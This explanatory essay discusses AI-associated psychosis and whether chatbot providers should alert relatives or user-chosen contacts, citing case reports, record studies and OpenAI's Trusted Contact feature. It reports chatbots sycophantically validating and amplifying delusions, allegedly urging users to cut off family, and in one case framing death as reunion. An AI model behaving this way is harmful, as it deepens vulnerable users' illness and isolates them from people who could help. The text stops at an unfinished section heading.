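# Should relatives have a role when an AI system detects that a user is losing touch with reality?

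## How chatbot users lose touch with reality, and where relatives could come in

AI-associated psychosis is the onset or worsening of psychotic symptoms, most often delusions, in people who spend long periods talking with an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT. Newspapers usually call it "AI psychosis", but it is not a recognised diagnosis. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) chose the term "AI-associated psychosis" because it means that the symptoms and chatbot use occur together, without implying that one causes the other.

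The company that runs the chatbot can store and scan what a user writes. The user's family sees other things, such as missed work, sleepless nights and odd talk at dinner. Either may notice a decline before any doctor does, but people disagree about whether they should ever share what they know with each other.

### Reality testing, delusion, psychosis, mania and insight

Reality testing is the ability to check one's beliefs and perceptions against outside evidence and revise them. People do much of this by mentioning an idea to a friend and watching the reaction.

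A delusion is a fixed false belief that a person holds despite strong contrary evidence and that the person's culture or religion does not explain. Suppose a woman believes that her phone listens to her conversations to choose the adverts she sees. She may be wrong, but her belief is not a delusion if she would give it up when a technician showed her that the microphone had been off all week. She would have a delusion if she were certain that the adverts were coded messages to her from an intelligence agency, and took the technician's test as proof that the technician worked for the agency.

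Psychosis seriously impairs a person's ability to tell what is real, usually with delusions, hallucinations (perceptions with no external source) or disorganised thinking. According to Au Yeung and colleagues, delusions dominate in the chatbot cases reported so far, while hallucinations are rare and disorganised speech is not prominent. A user may therefore still write fluent, orderly messages about something wholly untrue. Common delusions are that the user is having a spiritual awakening or has a spiritual mission, that the chatbot is conscious or divine, and that it returns the user's love.

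Mania is a period of extreme, sometimes reckless energy and elevated or irritable mood, with or without delusions. Insight is a person's awareness that their experiences may be symptoms of illness. A person who lacks insight sees no reason to look for help, so someone else often has to act first.

### A case from Denmark

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Klaus Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use. He was writing his master's thesis during a stressful period, with an injured foot and illness in the family. Until then he had used ChatGPT for mundane tasks. About three months before he entered hospital, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary and asked it for a psychological assessment. The answer impressed him, and he later told a Danish newspaper, "It felt as though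 it knew me."

Over the next four weeks he came to believe that he belonged to "the Herd", his and ChatGPT's name for a secret resistance movement rooted in a force as old as the universe. He thought he had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the US tariffs imposed in April 2025. Psychiatrists call such beliefs delusions of grandeur (that one has special power or importance) and delusions of reference (that unrelated events have a personal meaning). ChatGPT validated the beliefs, linked them to events in the news and advised him not to share his thoughts with people who did not understand him. He wrote to several politicians.

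His family had noticed a change in him about eight weeks before he was admitted, and their intervention eventually brought him to hospital. He went in voluntarily, though staff later gave him a sedative injection against his will. On the ward he kept writing to ChatGPT, whose replies still affirmed that his ideas were real. Munkholm, the psychiatrist who treated him, read the whole log afterwards. Munkholm and Østergaard report finding no sign in it that ChatGPT had ever flagged the man's state as a concern.

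The clinicians had also missed a lot. Munkholm realized how grandiose the delusions were only after reading the log several months after discharge, and then settled on a diagnosis of a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms. The man later explained that he had still been psychotic when he left the ward but had known what to say to get out. He never took the antipsychotic the hospital prescribed. Three weeks after discharge he had regained insight into the episode, and at seven months he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

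### How a long conversation strengthens a delusion

Chatbots tend to agree with and flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy and attribute largely to training. Developers ask people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more answers like those rated highly. Raters tend to prefer answers that match their existing beliefs, accurate or not, so the adjustment favours agreement. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a test called Psychosis-bench, which runs models through simulated conversations based on press reports. Every model tested reinforced delusions to some degree. On average, the models offered a safety intervention, such as a suggestion to seek help, in only about 40% of the turns that called for one. Larger models did no better on delusions than smaller ones.

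A separate evaluation of three versions of ChatGPT, summarised in March 2026 in the JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, found high rates of inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies in all three. GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people used. Developers have since released newer models, and these results don't show how strong the tendency is in them.

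A chatbot adds to a delusion as well as agreeing with it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, describes an "amplification spiral," proposed by Augustin and colleagues, in which the chatbot's replies take up the user's own language, draw on what the user has disclosed, and endorse the result. In the Danish case, ChatGPT drew on the man's diary and connected his thoughts to the tariff dispute as it unfolded. Au Yeung and colleagues distinguish chatbots from social media feeds, where influence runs mostly one way, because a user's messages shape the chatbot's replies and those replies shape what the user believes next. Østergaard had already outlined the same sequence in *Chatbots and delusions*, where a user prone to psychosis offers a slightly improbable thought, the chatbot confirms it, and the user's next thought builds on it.

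The psychiatrists Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, argue that lonely users can come to rely on a chatbot for company and so lose the friends and relatives who would have challenged their beliefs. They contrast this with cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, in which a therapist keeps the patient's trust while gently questioning the belief. A chatbot that reflects the belief back keeps the user's trust but doesn't question the belief. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) adds that users usually lose touch with reality over days or weeks, rarely at a single tipping point. Disrupted sleep, withdrawal from human contact and a narrowing of attention around the chatbot may come before any marked crisis. A partner or parent could notice all of these without reading the chat.

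Østergaard suspects that chatbots contribute to mania in a somewhat different way. He proposes that they may reinforce elated mood and self-esteem, keep pace with racing thoughts, fuel hypersexuality or reduce the user's sleep. The Danish man's case fits this only partly. He was more active and talkative than usual, but he did not need less sleep and his sexual interest did not change.

None of this shows whether the chatbot causes the illness. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training at the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that heavy chatbot use may instead be an early sign of it. He compares it to the many showers that one of his patients, who has bipolar disorder, takes during manic episodes, which are an early sign of the mania rather than its cause. The chatbot may also have worsened or hastened an episode that would have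 happened anyway.

Most published cases leave room for Sarma's doubts. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), which Sarma co-wrote, describes a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis or mania who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. Her chat log showed ChatGPT reinforcing the idea, but she also had depression, took medication for attention deficit disorder and had been short of sleep. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026), Shah and Morrin report on a man in his thirties who had taken several drugs before he became ill, and they do not regard the chatbot as the primary cause. The Danish man had no such history, which makes his case the most suggestive of the three. Munkholm and Østergaard agree with him that he would not have become ill without ChatGPT. But they concede that nobody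 can know what would have happened without it, and first episodes of mania often begin in early adulthood.

The uncertainty about cause matters a lot in judging whether a provider is to blame. It matters less in deciding whether anyone should step in, because a conversation full of delusions is evidence of a decline even if it didn't cause the decline.

### How common it appears to be

The largest count so far comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where clinicians had noticed more patients arriving with delusions that involved AI. Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the centre's electronic health records from December 2022 to April 2026 and published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, they looked for words such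 as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then discarded notes that were not about AI and patients whose primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. Three raters read the remaining notes.

That left 73 patients. The raters judged that 28 had AI psychosis, meaning psychosis linked with chatbot use. Another 17 had used AI in ways that seemed neutral, and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. The 28 linked cases were 0.013% of the 215,712 people who had received mental health care at the centre, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Because that percentage is a share of everyone in mental health care there, it is not the risk for a chatbot user or for a person with psychosis.

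The raters also sorted the linked cases by the chatbot's role. In 64% it was an "amplifier" that worsened existing symptoms, and in 21% it was the "object" of the delusion. It rarely set off new symptoms. Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model. But ChatGPT's audience was also growing, so the timing doesn't show whether the model or the larger audience explains the pattern. The study covers a single site, and nobody has clinically validated its rating system.

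Østergaard's group in Denmark had done a similar search earlier, described in Aarhus University's *New research*. The group searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients in the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and likely misspellings. The search, which ran from September 2022 to June 2025, found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two assessors read the notes and agreed that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Delusions were the most common problem, with 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm and by eating disorders. The notes also showed 32 patients using chatbots in ways that looked constructive, such as to understand their symptoms or ease loneliness.

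The Danish group found about one case involving delusions for every 4,900 patients, and the Vanderbilt group found one linked case for every 7,700. Both rates are probably too low. They leave out people who never reach psychiatric care, and a keyword search finds only what a clinician thought to write down. The Danish clinicians did not ask patients systematically about chatbots, and when the man with the diary was in hospital, the staff did not realise that ChatGPT had played any part. He made the connection public about six months after discharge, when he read an article in the newspaper *Weekendavisen* whose reporters had looked for Danish cases and found none.

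Records don't prove cause either, because they don't show how the same patients would have fared without chatbots. A note that mentions ChatGPT beside a delusion fits Sarma's reading as well as Østergaard's. The rise in such notes in the Danish records is also ambiguous because, as Østergaard acknowledges, staff have become more aware of the technology and mention it more.

Østergaard calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg". But John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told the Harvard Gazette (*What to make of AI psychosis*, 2026) that after reading the news he expected a wave of such patients in his clinic, and it never came. This is only one psychiatrist's experience, but it carries some weight, because poor note-taking could hardly hide a large increase in psychosis, even if it hid the chatbot's part in an illness. OpenAI estimates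 that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that figure includes people who would have been ill anyway. The problem therefore seems rare among psychiatric patients, and nobody has yet measured it among chatbot users at large.

### What the first-episode finding means

About 61% of the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis were in their first psychotic episode, against 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. The 61% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 28 patients, with a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 76%. Clinicians may also take a fuller history from patients they have never met, which would lead them to record chatbot use more often in first-episode patients.

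Most of these patients were in a first episode, yet the chatbot mostly worsened symptoms they already had. Both findings make sense if the illness had begun, unrecognised, before the conversations affected it. A chatbot supplies answers at any hour, and Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt investigators, told Psychiatric News that early psychosis is confusing and that people in it are "hungry for answers".

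This matters for the role of relatives because many people in a first episode have no diagnosis, clinician or crisis plan. A person with a long-standing psychotic illness may have a psychiatrist to ring, a family that knows the warning signs, and perhaps an advance directive, which is a set of instructions they wrote while well for what should happen if they become unwell. Some people in a first episode have had care before, like the woman in Pierre and colleagues' report, but the Danish man had not. When he became ill, only his family and OpenAI were in a position to notice. His family could see that his behaviour had changed, but a chatbot had advised him to keep his thoughts to himself. OpenAI's systems had a full week-by-week record of his delusions but no information about his life outside the chat.

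Families have been looking for someone to tell. Since 2023, Østergaard has received numerous messages about chatbots and delusions from users and "especially from their relatives", according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

### Outward alerts and inward reports

A provider could send a relative or other contact a message about a user (an outward alert), or a relative could send one to the provider (an inward report). In the Danish case, OpenAI might have alerted the man's parents some weeks before his admission that his conversations gave cause for concern. The parents might also have written to OpenAI that their son was talking about a resistance movement and spending his days with ChatGPT. OpenAI could then have reviewed the account or changed how the chatbot responded to him. It need not have told the parents anything in return, not even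 whether he had an account.

Alerting another person discloses something about the user, so it matters a good deal whether the user agreed to it beforehand. A trusted contact is someone the user names in advance and agrees may be alerted. This person may be a friend or carer instead of a relative. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature works this way, though it concerns self-harm, not delusions. Without prior consent, the provider would have to decide whom to tell and then find that person. Consent given in advance respects the user's choice, but the user has to make that choice while well, and a man with no history of mental illness who opens ChatGPT for help with a thesis has little reason to think of it.

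Four positions follow from these choices. Some hold that the provider should alert a relative when the signs are serious enough, even if the user never agreed to it. Others would allow an alert only to a trusted contact chosen by the user. A third position is that the provider should accept reports from relatives and act on them within the product, but disclose nothing about the user. The fourth leaves relatives out and relies on the provider to make the chatbot respond more safely and to point the user towards professional help.

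## The case for alerting relatives even without prior consent

Supporters of alerting a relative without the user's consent argue that a person who has lost insight into their illness will neither seek help nor agree to let anyone else seek it for them. They add that the chatbot may hold the only clear evidence of the decline, and that the company running it is more than a bystander because its product may have fed the delusion. They also argue that a two-line message asking a parent to check in, without revealing any of the conversation, would do the user little harm compared with a death or a ruined life. If all four claims hold in a given case, staying silent protects the user's privacy but risks much greater harm.

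Bereaved parents have come closest to making this case in public, though they rarely state it in full. Laura Reiley, a journalist whose daughter Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide, asked in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (The New York Times, 2025) whether the chatbot should have reported the danger to "someone who could have intervened". She didn't say that this person should be a relative. Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam also died by suicide, said of ChatGPT, "It knows that he's suicidal with a plan, and it doesn't do anything" (quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*).

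Other families have made this argument in lawsuits. In the Shamblin case, another suicide, the parents list "robust crisis escalation" among the safer designs they say OpenAI could have used, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes a suit alleging that Google's chatbot, Gemini, helped a 13-year-old plan her suicide without alerting her parents or school. But Emma and Adam Raine were children, and parents already have authority over a child's care, so their cases offer little guidance on what a company may tell the parents of an adult.

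In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, the law professor Lior (2026) argues that AI companies could owe users a duty of protection, which might include warning "authorities or designated family members" of self-harm. She adds that even adults may need to name an emergency contact before they use a chatbot. That requirement would not cover alerting a relative the user never named. For adults, the case for alerting relatives without prior consent is therefore mostly an inference from what families say went wrong.

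### Jonathan Gavalas

Jonathan Gavalas was 36 and ran the daily operations of his father's debt-relief business in Florida. He died by suicide in October 2025, and in March 2026 his father, Joel, sued Google for wrongful death. The following account of the conversations is an allegation, drawn largely from the complaint.

*Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) reports that Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel plans. He was going through a divorce and had no documented history of mental illness. He switched to Gemini's voice mode and within weeks believed that it was conscious, that it was his wife and that someone was holding it captive near Miami's airport. When he asked whether they were role-playing, Gemini allegedly said no. It also allegedly told him that federal agents were watching him, and that his father was a foreign asset and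 he should cut off contact with him. On 29 September he drove to the airport area with knives to intercept a truck, which never came. Three days later he killed himself, after Gemini had allegedly described death as the way for them to be together.

According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content. Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* recounts that Google never restricted the account, even after Gavalas uploaded photos of knives and a video of himself crying.

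Google's spokesperson called the conversations a lengthy fantasy role play, and the company's public statement said that Gemini "clarified that it was AI" and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. Transcripts reviewed by the Wall Street Journal partly support this. They show Gemini reminding Gavalas several times that it was a language model engaged in role play, and at times trying to end the conversation, after which the story resumed. But Google directed all of these measures at Gavalas himself, and a hotline number was of little use to him while he believed he was rescuing his wife.

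Joel Gavalas worked with his son Jonathan. In an interview published in To Vima's *Gemini said they could only be together if he killed himself*, he recalled Jonathan saying that Gemini had convinced him AI can be real, which Joel found odd but not alarming. In late September, Jonathan abruptly quit the business and then stopped answering. Joel called his former wife, told her something wasn't right, and went with her to the house, where they found their son dead. About two weeks later, he found the chat logs, which ran to 2,000 printed pages.

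### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide, but nothing in her mother's accounts suggests that she had lost touch with reality. She knew that she was unwell, saw a therapist and looked for treatment. She also set up ChatGPT as a therapist called Harry, using instructions she found on Reddit.

Around early November 2024, Sophie told Harry that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving. The chatbot urged her to reach out to someone. At one point she replied that she had told nobody about her suicidal thoughts and didn't intend to. On 14 December she called her parents from West Virginia and said she had considered taking her own life. They drove there to fetch her, and she persuaded them that the moment had passed, Reiley told Hepburn in *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter's ChatGPT Log*. Sophie died on 4 February 2025. Her therapist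 never knew she was suicidal. Her best friend found the ChatGPT log that July.

Rottenberg's case shows how much a chatbot can record that close and capable relatives miss, though it can't show how to treat someone without insight. She had moved in with her parents, and her father is a psychologist who studies depression, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). She had explicitly told ChatGPT her plan about five weeks before she called them.

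### Whether a deluded person's refusal counts

Adults are normally entitled to refuse help, even foolishly. Someone who favours alerts without consent can accept this and still argue that a person who refuses because of a delusion may not be refusing the help actually offered. If a man bars his door to an ambulance crew because he thinks they are assassins, nobody has learned whether he would refuse medical care. Similarly, if Google had asked Gavalas on 29 September whether it could ring his father, he might well have answered in the belief that his father was a foreign agent.

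Rottenberg, by contrast, understood what she was refusing. WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple* reports that she instructed ChatGPT not to refer her to professionals or outside resources and to keep everything private. Shame may have driven that choice, as her mother believes, but her grasp of reality was intact, so only the danger of death could have justified overriding it. For Gavalas, by the end, both the danger of death and a lack of insight were reasons to alert relatives. Many deluded users are in no evident danger, so only their lack of insight could justify an alert.

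Insight also comes in degrees. Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old cybersecurity worker in Wisconsin with no psychiatric history, survived what his lawyers call an AI-related delusional disorder. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on his behalf against OpenAI, alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he had made faster-than-light travel possible. When his mother took him to an emergency room, he agreed to be admitted. He told the staff that he had "found out the truth" and had to protect it, and he signed himself out within 24 hours. A person can evidently accept help one day and refuse it the next in the same delusional state. A careful version of the view would therefore have the provider ask the user before alerting relatives, and override a refusal only when it plainly came from the delusion.

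### What the provider can see

The value of a chatbot's evidence depends partly on timing. Irwin sent ChatGPT 1,460 messages over 21 and 22 May 2025. On 24 May his family watched him pace and talk to himself at his birthday party and, according to the complaint, had no way to know why. But he had told his mother about his discovery by 18 May, and she got him to hospital on 26 May without hearing from OpenAI. An alert would have gained her about a week at most.

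That week might have mattered. Irwin had told ChatGPT that a talk with his mother "grounded" him, and it allegedly replied that she had looked at him as if he were still 12. Her words still had some effect on him then, but very little after he left hospital. His family had to stop him from jumping out of a moving car, and two days after his first admission he was involuntarily admitted to a psychiatric unit. The objection that relatives may already know and be powerless therefore applies most strongly to late alerts. An early alert has a better chance of helping but relies on weaker signs.

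Rottenberg's parents knew from mid-December that their daughter had been suicidal, but that wasn't enough. A message in January could have alerted them that she still was, which she was working hard to hide.

Sometimes the relative is the one in danger. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut in 2025. Her heirs allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT deepened his paranoid delusions and directed them at her. According to the suit, quoted in Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), she had never used ChatGPT and "had no ability to protect herself from a danger she could not see." The ordinary reason for warning someone of a threat would have justified alerting her, even without her son's consent.

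Even so, a provider may not know that a user is ill. The 38 "sensitive query" flags on Gavalas's account were for messages about self-harm and violence, and nobody has shown that any of them recorded a judgement about psychosis. His father's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said it wasn't clear whether the most alarming conversations ever reached Google's human reviewers, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old*. The suit also faults Google for having no alerts that identify psychosis, as ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt* notes. So on the family's own account, Google had evidence that possibly nobody had read. Thirty-eight flags in five weeks were ample reason for a person to read the conversations, but not to ring his father before doing so. In OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature for self-harm,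 trained staff already review alerts before the company sends them. Even with that step, some alerts would be wrong, and Lior concedes that there would probably be many false alarms.

### What a company owes when its product took part

A hiker who sees a stranger on a dangerous path may owe him a warning, but a guide who sent him there owes him more, even if the guide meant no harm. Similarly, if an AI system has helped lead a user to lose touch with reality, the company that runs it has a stronger duty to help than a bystander would, and it can't excuse itself from alerting relatives just by saying that the user's condition is a private matter.

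The comparison fits some providers closely if, as alleged, Gemini told Gavalas to cut off his father and ChatGPT belittled the mother who had steadied Irwin. In the Danish case, the doctor read the log himself and found that ChatGPT had advised the man to keep his thoughts from people who wouldn't understand. A company whose product has pushed a user's family away has a particular reason to involve them again. Without that reason, it could claim that repairing the chatbot met its obligation.

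The claim that a provider owes more than a bystander has two weaknesses. First, how far chatbots cause these illnesses, rather than worsen or merely record them, is unsettled, and the less the product contributed, the closer the provider is to being a bystander. Second, a provider could owe more without owing an alert. Joel Gavalas complains that Google never restricted the account, which Google could have done without telling anyone. Supporters of alerts can answer that a restriction leaves an ill person alone and may not hold. In a case about violence, OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia, who then opened a second account and months later carried out a school shooting.

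### What a short message costs

OpenAI already sends the kind of message that supporters have in mind, but only to people the user has chosen. According to NPR, OpenAI tells the user's Trusted Contact only that the user has mentioned self-harm in a way that may be worrying, and suggests getting in touch. It doesn't share anything the user wrote.

Such a message discloses little because it is vague, but its vagueness also limits its effect. A bare request to check on Jonathan would have reached a father who worked with him and had seen nothing alarming. A message that he believed he was married to Gemini and had driven to Miami with knives would have made almost any parent go to him immediately, but it would also have disclosed the main content of the conversation. Supporters can't claim that an alert would be as effective as the second message while disclosing as little as the first. They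 could defend a compromise, such as asking the father to see him that day and not to rely on his reassurances.

Google would also have had to choose whom to alert. Gavalas's wife was the obvious next of kin, but he had pleaded not guilty to a pending charge of domestic violence against her, and in September he had agreed to have no contact with her. His father, Joel, was the better choice, but Google would have had to work that out from conversations in which Gemini was allegedly calling Joel a foreign agent.

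Alerting relatives also has a downside for other users, which Reiley herself raised. She told Hepburn that many people confide in chatbots because a chatbot "does not have the power to rat them out." If chatbots gained that power, some people would stop confiding in them, and the provider would lose the evidence that made an alert possible. Reiley told NPR she thinks that without ChatGPT her daughter's distress would have had "more spillover into her relationships with real people", which suggests that a user who stops confiding in software may start confiding in a friend. She may be right about her daughter, but Sophie was also hiding her thoughts from her therapist, perhaps, Reiley suggests, for fear of being committed, and she might have told no one.

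### When the user is deluded but in no danger

A woman might be certain that ChatGPT is conscious and in love with her, yet still sleep, go to work, pay her rent and tell nobody. She doesn't recognize that this is a delusion, it shows only in her chats, and the chatbot's replies have encouraged it. The case for alerting her brother fails first on the claim that the benefit justifies the harm of exposing her. An alert would expose her just as much as it would have exposed Gavalas, with no threatened death to weigh against that harm.

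The remaining risk is that she will come to serious harm later. This happened quickly to Irwin, who alleges that he spent 63 days in hospital and lost his home. But the people who sue are those for whom things went badly. Dupré (2026), in *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide of Woman Who Walked Into Traffic*, counts more than two dozen suits over psychological and other harm linked to ChatGPT, and no comparable count exists of users who held strange beliefs for a month and then dropped them. Without one, supporters can't show that alerting the brother would do more good than harm.

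A narrower rule would send an alert without consent only when a delusion comes with signs of rapid worsening, such as days without sleep. The woman in love with ChatGPT would keep her privacy. Irwin's lawyers say he sent 467 messages on 18 and 19 May and hadn't slept in days, so he would have met this test a week before his mother took him to hospital.

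## The case for alerting only a person the user chose in advance

Supporters of trusted contacts accept that people who don't recognize that they are ill may be unable to ask for help, but hold that only the user, while well, can give a provider permission to tell someone. If Jacob Irwin had told OpenAI in January 2025 that it could contact his mother if he seemed to be losing touch with reality, an alert to her in May would have carried out his own wish, and nobody would have had to decide whether his delusion had invalidated a refusal.

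Philosophers call such a choice precommitment. A person who expects to judge badly later decides now what should happen then. Ulysses ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A man with bipolar disorder does much the same if he gives his sister his credit cards whenever he feels a manic episode coming. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* contains a mild version of the idea, suggesting that users tell the person they choose that they sometimes can't bring themselves to ask for help when things are bad.

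Choosing a contact in advance also lets the user decide whom the company should tell. Without that choice, Google would have had to work out from Jonathan Gavalas's chats that his father was a better person to call than his wife. A user can name a friend, leave out a parent who would make things worse, and discuss beforehand what the friend should do. Advance choice also greatly weakens Laura Reiley's worry that people will stop confiding in a chatbot that can report them, because the chatbot would not send alerts about someone who never named a contact.

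Some people at risk want this option. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs the suicide prevention non-profit Now Matters Now, held focus groups in 2026 with people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), she said they thought it would help to choose a contact in advance "while they were thinking clearly". However, they were talking about suicide, not about losing touch with reality, and they already belonged to peer support groups, so they knew from experience that other people could help.

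Advance consent covers only what the user meant it to cover. A man who agrees that a friend may be told about his suicidal messages hasn't agreed that the friend may be told he thinks he is a prophet. If he hasn't named a contact, the provider can't alert anyone, however alarming his messages become. In March 2026, Futurism asked what OpenAI would do if a user who had listed no contact showed signs of a crisis. People who hold strictly to advance consent have to answer that the provider should then rely on safer replies and referrals to professional help.

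### When the user withdraws consent while deluded

Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder names her brother as her contact in March. In October she becomes convinced that he is poisoning her, and she removes him in the chatbot's settings. The provider can either honour the removal and lose the person she chose for this situation, or ignore it and alert a man she now fears.

One reason to honour her removal of her brother is respect for what she wants today. Another is that the provider cannot tell from a click on "remove" whether he has become violent or the two have simply fallen out, and even her messages may not make this clear.

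The argument for alerting the chosen person even if the user now objects is that she foresaw this situation when she chose them. Psychiatry has long dealt with the same problem in advance directives. Some people write a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, which instructs clinicians to treat them even if they object once ill. In Washington State, someone who has lost the capacity to make decisions can revoke a mental health advance directive only if they chose to keep that power when they wrote it.

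Many people who have been through mania want instructions they gave while well to override what they say when ill. Gergel and colleagues (2021) surveyed 565 people in the UK with bipolar disorder, and 82% endorsed self-binding directives. Most of those in favour said that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. The respondents were volunteers considering treatment by clinicians, not messages from a software company. Still, their answers suggest that a binding instruction is not necessarily an imposition on the person who gives it.

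A binding alert would intrude less than binding treatment, since a friend who receives a message can only call or visit. But the provider is much less able than a clinician to judge when the instruction should take effect. In Washington, health professionals or a court must determine that the person has lost capacity. OpenAI would have to infer loss of capacity from text, and if it was wrong, it would override a competent adult who had good reason to change her mind.

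A waiting period might work better than either rule. At set-up, the woman could choose to have any removal take effect after three days, while keeping the right to replace her brother with someone else at once. If she became afraid of him in October, she could name a friend instead, and somebody would still receive an alert. The delay would be risky for anyone whose controlling partner had pressed them into naming him, so it should be an option and not the default. People who know from experience that they lose insight have the best reason to choose it.

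### How OpenAI's Trusted Contact works

OpenAI began rolling out its Trusted Contact feature on 7 May 2026. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how it works. In ChatGPT's settings, an adult user can name one person aged at least 18, or 19 in South Korea. That person receives an invitation explaining the role, and the feature becomes active only if they accept within a week. If they decline or don't respond in time, the user can name someone else. The contact doesn't need a ChatGPT account and can leave the role at any time.

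Automated systems then look for conversations in which the user may be discussing self-harm in a way that indicates a serious safety concern. When they find one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to reach out to that person first, and suggests opening lines. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to complete these reviews in under an hour, but its launch statement includes no figures on how often the team meets that target.

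If the reviewers conclude that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short notification by email, by text message or in the app. It gives only the general reason for the alert, without quotations or transcripts, encourages the contact to check in, and links to guidance on how to have that conversation. The sample notification in *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for the feature, also tells recipients that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe and that the system may have misread how the user feels.

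According to the help page, a conversation goes to human reviewers only if the user has received the notice. This keeps OpenAI from reporting on people without their knowledge, and it may lead a suicidal person who still has insight to call the friend before OpenAI writes. It could work badly for someone with paranoid delusions. A user who suspects surveillance would learn that strangers were about to read the conversation and perhaps write to his brother. He could then remove his brother as his contact, which Trusted Contact allows at any time, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether a removal during the review stops the alert.

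### Self-harm, but not delusions or mania

Before the launch, Futurism asked whether the feature would respond only to an explicit intention to harm someone, or also to signs that a user was manic, delusional or psychotic. At launch it covered only self-harm, and in August 2026 the help page mentioned only suicide. By December 2026 there was no sign that OpenAI had extended the feature to delusions or mania.

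In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise and support people in distress, focusing on psychosis and mania as well as suicide and emotional reliance on AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* (2025). But OpenAI has no arrangement for telling a user's chosen contact when the user seems psychotic.

This leaves out most of the harm at issue. The Danish student wrote to ChatGPT about a secret resistance movement and the stock market. Even if he had named his mother as his contact, nothing in the published account of his conversations would have led OpenAI to write to her. In his last days, Gavalas talked of dying, and a feature like OpenAI's might have detected that, but not the belief he had formed over weeks that Gemini was his captive wife.

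To extend the feature, OpenAI would need another detector and a different message. It would also have to ask existing users for consent again, because they agreed to alerts about self-harm. A friend who reads that someone has discussed suicide knows roughly what to ask about, but if the alert says the person "may be losing touch with reality", the friend might call, hear a fluent and cheerful account of a scientific breakthrough, and conclude that the software had made a mistake.

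The user could solve part of this problem in advance. A woman who has been manic before might write that the system should alert her brother if she has gone two nights without sleep and is messaging about a business that will make her rich, and that he should come in person because she is persuasive on the phone. Clinicians already help patients write instructions like these. Trusted Contact lets users choose who receives an alert, but not what triggers it or what it discloses. This may not matter much for self-harm, but delusions differ so widely between people that a single standard message would often be of little use.

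### How hard the feature is to find

A contact chosen in advance is useful only if people know they can choose one. In September 2026 the NPR reporter Rhitu Chatterjee, who uses ChatGPT, noticed that ChatGPT had never notified her about its Trusted Contact feature. It hadn't notified her editor or several other users either. When her colleague Megan Lim, who had never used the chatbot, opened an account, the app asked her to choose a voice but didn't mention the feature.

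Lim asked ChatGPT about Trusted Contact. It answered that it could see no such feature and suggested she was thinking of another app. It confirmed that the feature existed, and that users had to turn it on in the settings, only when Chatterjee insisted. An OpenAI spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that Trusted Contact doesn't yet work with ChatGPT's voice mode, though the company is working on it. This gap is significant because Gavalas's beliefs took hold after he switched to voice mode in Gemini.

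Shared workspaces, including ChatGPT Edu accounts for universities, don't have the feature. First episodes of psychosis and mania often occur in early adulthood, so a student who chats mostly through a university account is in the age group most at risk but can't name a contact there.

The feature seems easy to set up once people find it. Whiteside found the steps simple, although she thought she might have struggled if she had been very upset. Raila reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the feature reaches a noticeable share of the million or more users who, by NPR's estimate, discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT each week.

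### What other companies offer adults

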